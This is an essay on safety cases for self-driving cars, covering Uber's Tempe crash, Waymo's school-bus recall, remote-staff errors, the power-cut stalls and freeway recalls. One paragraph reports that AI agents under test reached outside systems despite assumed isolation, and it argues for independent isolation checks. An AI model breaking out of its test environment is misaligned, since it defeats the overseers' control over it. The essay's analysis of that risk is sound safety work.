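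Uber had removed the second operator, disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and chosen not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable. Each decision made the pedestrian's safety depend more on the remaining operator's attention. A reviewer who examined the decisions separately might have accepted all three, just as a team might have accepted the hill and the leaves in the shuttle case.

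Uber's testing division had no formal safety plan or safety department when one of its cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018, so it probably had no safety case either. When it resumed testing that December, each car carried two operators and a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking on, removed its own software's pause before emergency braking, and let the software predict that pedestrians might cross anywhere. It also cut the top speed from 45 to 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is weak evidence about other crashes, because the engineers already knew the details of this one when they changed the software.

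### Cars that stopped for a school bus and drove on

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stopped or slowed for such buses but sometimes then drove past while children were getting on or off.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Its cars had long included features that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended. After that, the software could calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and make the car drive off.

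The features had not changed, but a change to another part of the software made them dangerous. Such ripple effects make safety cases hard to maintain. As with Cruise's pullover, the dangerous behaviour came from a rule against obstructing traffic.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known event, which Waymo's monitoring of its fleet picks up |
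| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent software fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs it on every affected car |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

As far as outsiders can reconstruct, the violated assumption was that a car that stops for a school bus stays stopped until the bus turns off its signals. Waymo uses a safety case when it approves software, but the argument is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contained this assumption or a test for it.

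Waymo was tracking a relevant measure, the rate at which its cars passed school buses, and its engineers found the fault while analysing a rise in that rate. But 38 days went by between the first known event and the decision to fix the software, and another 18 before the last car had the fix. The fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks, based on the two million a week that NHTSA gives in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA opened its investigation with that document after a media report about a car in Atlanta, and judged that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

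Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to halt operations around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Supporters of safety performance indicators prescribe this kind of restriction while engineers look for a cause. It would have been a cheaper response, with Waymo losing a few hours of business a day on a limited number of streets. Education Week (2026) reports that the district was still exploring legal action in January.

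The fault caused no collisions. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. This comparison is a reasonable way to judge how urgent the problem is, but a poor reason to tolerate it, because a human driver who passes a bus makes one mistake, while a software fault can repeat that mistake across the fleet.

### A majority of an unknown number

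Waymo, the school districts and NHTSA have counted different things. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, Austin's schools documented 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring the district about its software. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix, since the installation took until 17 November. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that Austin officials pointed to at least three incidents after the update. Education Week reports that Atlanta's schools have recorded nine violations since May 2025. The August release cannot explain all nine if any of them happened before it.

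In November 2026, NHTSA announced that most of the Waymo school bus incidents it knew of had occurred after the software fix, and opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the public filing omits the total number of incidents.

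The word "majority" does not show whether the fix worked, although it sounds damning. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo completed the fix. About 36 weeks of school then passed before NHTSA opened its query, and the fleet was growing. Suppose there were 100 incidents in all, and the fleet drove two million miles a week in the first period and an average of three million in the second.

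| Incidents before and after the fix | Rate before, per million miles | Rate after, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| 10 and 90 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The rate falls by three quarters in the first row and rises by half in the second. Both rows have a majority after the fix.

The absence of citations since March is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a car can break the law without receiving a citation, as happened in the first event that Waymo traced to the fault.

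### When the remote answer is wrong or late

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a query to Waymo's remote staff about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the incident, and the investigation is still open.

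That account gives no sign that the fault Waymo had fixed in November was involved. The claim that cars stay stopped for school buses rested on at least two assumptions, one about the software and one about the staff. Fixing the software did not address the assumption about the staff, so an engineer who tested only the new software could have found nothing wrong.

This complicates the case for making cars wait for human confirmation, which would probably have helped in the Cruise collision. It is still a good safeguard, but a developer has to measure how often the humans are wrong. One way is to mix in questions with known answers, as airports do when they add images of weapons to the X-rays that baggage screeners check. Another is to require a second opinion whenever the employee's answer contradicts the car's sensor data.

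There can also be too few people to answer the cars' requests. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars needed remote confirmation at once, and cars stalled in the streets. If 300 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, two or three employees are kept busy, and a staff of ten has plenty of spare capacity. But if failed traffic lights make each car ask again five minutes after its last answer, ten employees can handle only 1,200 requests an hour, or one per car every 15 minutes, so each car drives for five minutes and then waits for ten.

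Whoever decided how many staff would answer the cars' requests must have assumed some rate of requests, but there is no public information on whether anybody recorded this as a safety assumption. The staffing may have been generous for ordinary days, when cars run into problems independently, but a power cut gives them all the same problem at once. Letting cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking staff would shorten the queue of requests, but it would mean relying more on the software.

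### Lanes, officers and test agents

In Waymo's freeway service, the same kind of assumption failed twice. In June 2026 the company notified NHTSA of a recall because its cars could enter freeway construction zones, according to the regulator's letter *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). In November, after further incidents in construction zones, California barred the cars from its freeways. Waymo stopped freeway service across the country only after this ban, and issued another recall, this time over closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

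The same article describes a recall with a subtler cause. A Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction, then something briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. The software seems to have depended on the officer staying visible. Few engineers would have thought to write down that assumption beforehand.

Several AI developers made a comparable assumption, that the AI agents they were testing were isolated, and disclosed in 2026 that the agents had reached outside systems. In September, OpenAI called for safety cases before training of the most capable models continues. A safety case would at least force a developer to state the isolation as a claim and cite evidence for it. But Uber had also stated its rule about phones, and stating it was not enough to protect anyone. A useful safety case for such tests would need a check on the isolation that does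 not depend on the team running the test, and an agreed point at which the test stops.

### Where each assumption got lost

Most entries in the last column are reconstructions, because only the companies know what they wrote down.

| Assumption | Earlier signal | How it probably survived |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians cross at crossings (Uber) | Operators met people crossing elsewhere | Never written down |
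| A police officer directing traffic stays in view (Waymo) | None public | Never written down |
| Requests for remote help do not all arrive together (Waymo) | None public | Never written down as a safety matter |
| The operator watches the road (Uber) | 18 phone violations | Written down, hardly monitored |
| Remote staff identify school buses correctly (Waymo) | None public | Written down, monitoring unknown |
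| Cars stay stopped for school buses (Waymo) | Rising rate of events in autumn 2025 | Monitored, acted on late |
| Cars keep out of closed freeway lanes (Waymo) | Recall in June 2026 | Monitored, acted on late |

These rows come from two companies and include only assumptions whose failure became public, so they are not a representative sample. Any false assumptions that Waymo's engineers corrected before they affected a car's driving would be missing. Waymo also dominates the list partly because it drives far more than its competitors and has to report what goes wrong.

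### Who would have caught them

A fair test of the five positions uses only what each company knew at the time. By that standard, the Tempe operator is the easiest case. Uber could have raised the objection "unless the operator is looking at a phone" without any foresight, because it already had a rule against phone use and 18 violations on file. Under Assurance 2.0, that objection would have left the claim about emergencies unsupported until Uber answered it or formally accepted the doubt. York's method might have allowed Uber to leave the problem unfixed, because a developer could have argued that a second employee in every car cost too much for the benefit. Uber did remove that employee.

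Calculation would have helped only if the inputs were accurate. An operator who looks away a third of the time can catch at most about two thirds of the emergencies that begin at random moments, but an analyst who entered 0.99 for "the operator is attentive" would have produced a reassuring result. Somebody had to watch the videos to learn how often the operator looked away, and the empirical camp would have asked for nothing more.

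Leveson's hazard analysis suits the one-second pause particularly well because it covers late commands and what a controller knows. Uber's software was designed to leave the emergency to the operator without alerting her.

The school bus case is harder to judge. Few reviewers would have predicted that a change to the prediction software would make a waiting car drive off. But an analyst who asked when a command to move is hazardous would have identified "while the stop arm is out", and every new release could have been tested for that. The empirical camp can claim that monitoring found the fault, but critics can answer that children were exposed to the faulty cars for eight weeks. A rule agreed in advance, such as suspending service near schools after the second unexplained event, would have reduced that exposure even if nobody understood the cause.

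Supporters of calculation can analyse the power cut with a Bayesian network, a tool that the others lack. A network with a node for "traffic lights fail across the city" would have shown all the requests for help arriving together. An analyst who treated the cars as independent would have calculated that such a surge was practically impossible. Applying York's guideword "more" to requests for help might have led analysts to consider the surge with less effort.

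None of the five would obviously have caught the officer who disappeared from view.

### The records that would settle it

NHTSA has already asked Waymo for much of the information outsiders would need to judge whether violated assumptions are found before they cause harm. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, a letter of 3 December 2025, it asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. For each incident, it requested the software version and, if nobody was on board to supervise, the time at which the car had requested remote help. It also asked for a dated list of every relevant software change and an explanation of how Waymo monitors whether its cars obey school bus signals.

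With those answers, anyone could calculate violations per encounter for each version and separate software errors from wrong human answers. If 2,895 cars each met one stopped bus a week, they would have about 104,000 encounters in 36 weeks of school, and 60 violations would be roughly one in 1,700. That rate can't be compared with the old software's, which isn't public either. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the new query will also look for what caused the incidents that happened after the fix. If most were caused by wrong answers from remote staff, the recall may have repaired what it promised to repair.

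Judging whether developers usually find false assumptions in time requires data on failures that never became incidents. Regulators could require companies to report every breached assumption, including those that hurt nobody, and to give the dates when the first signal appeared, when the company restricted operation and when it corrected the fault. For the school buses, the public record dates the first signal to 22 September and the correction to 17 November, but gives no date for any restriction.
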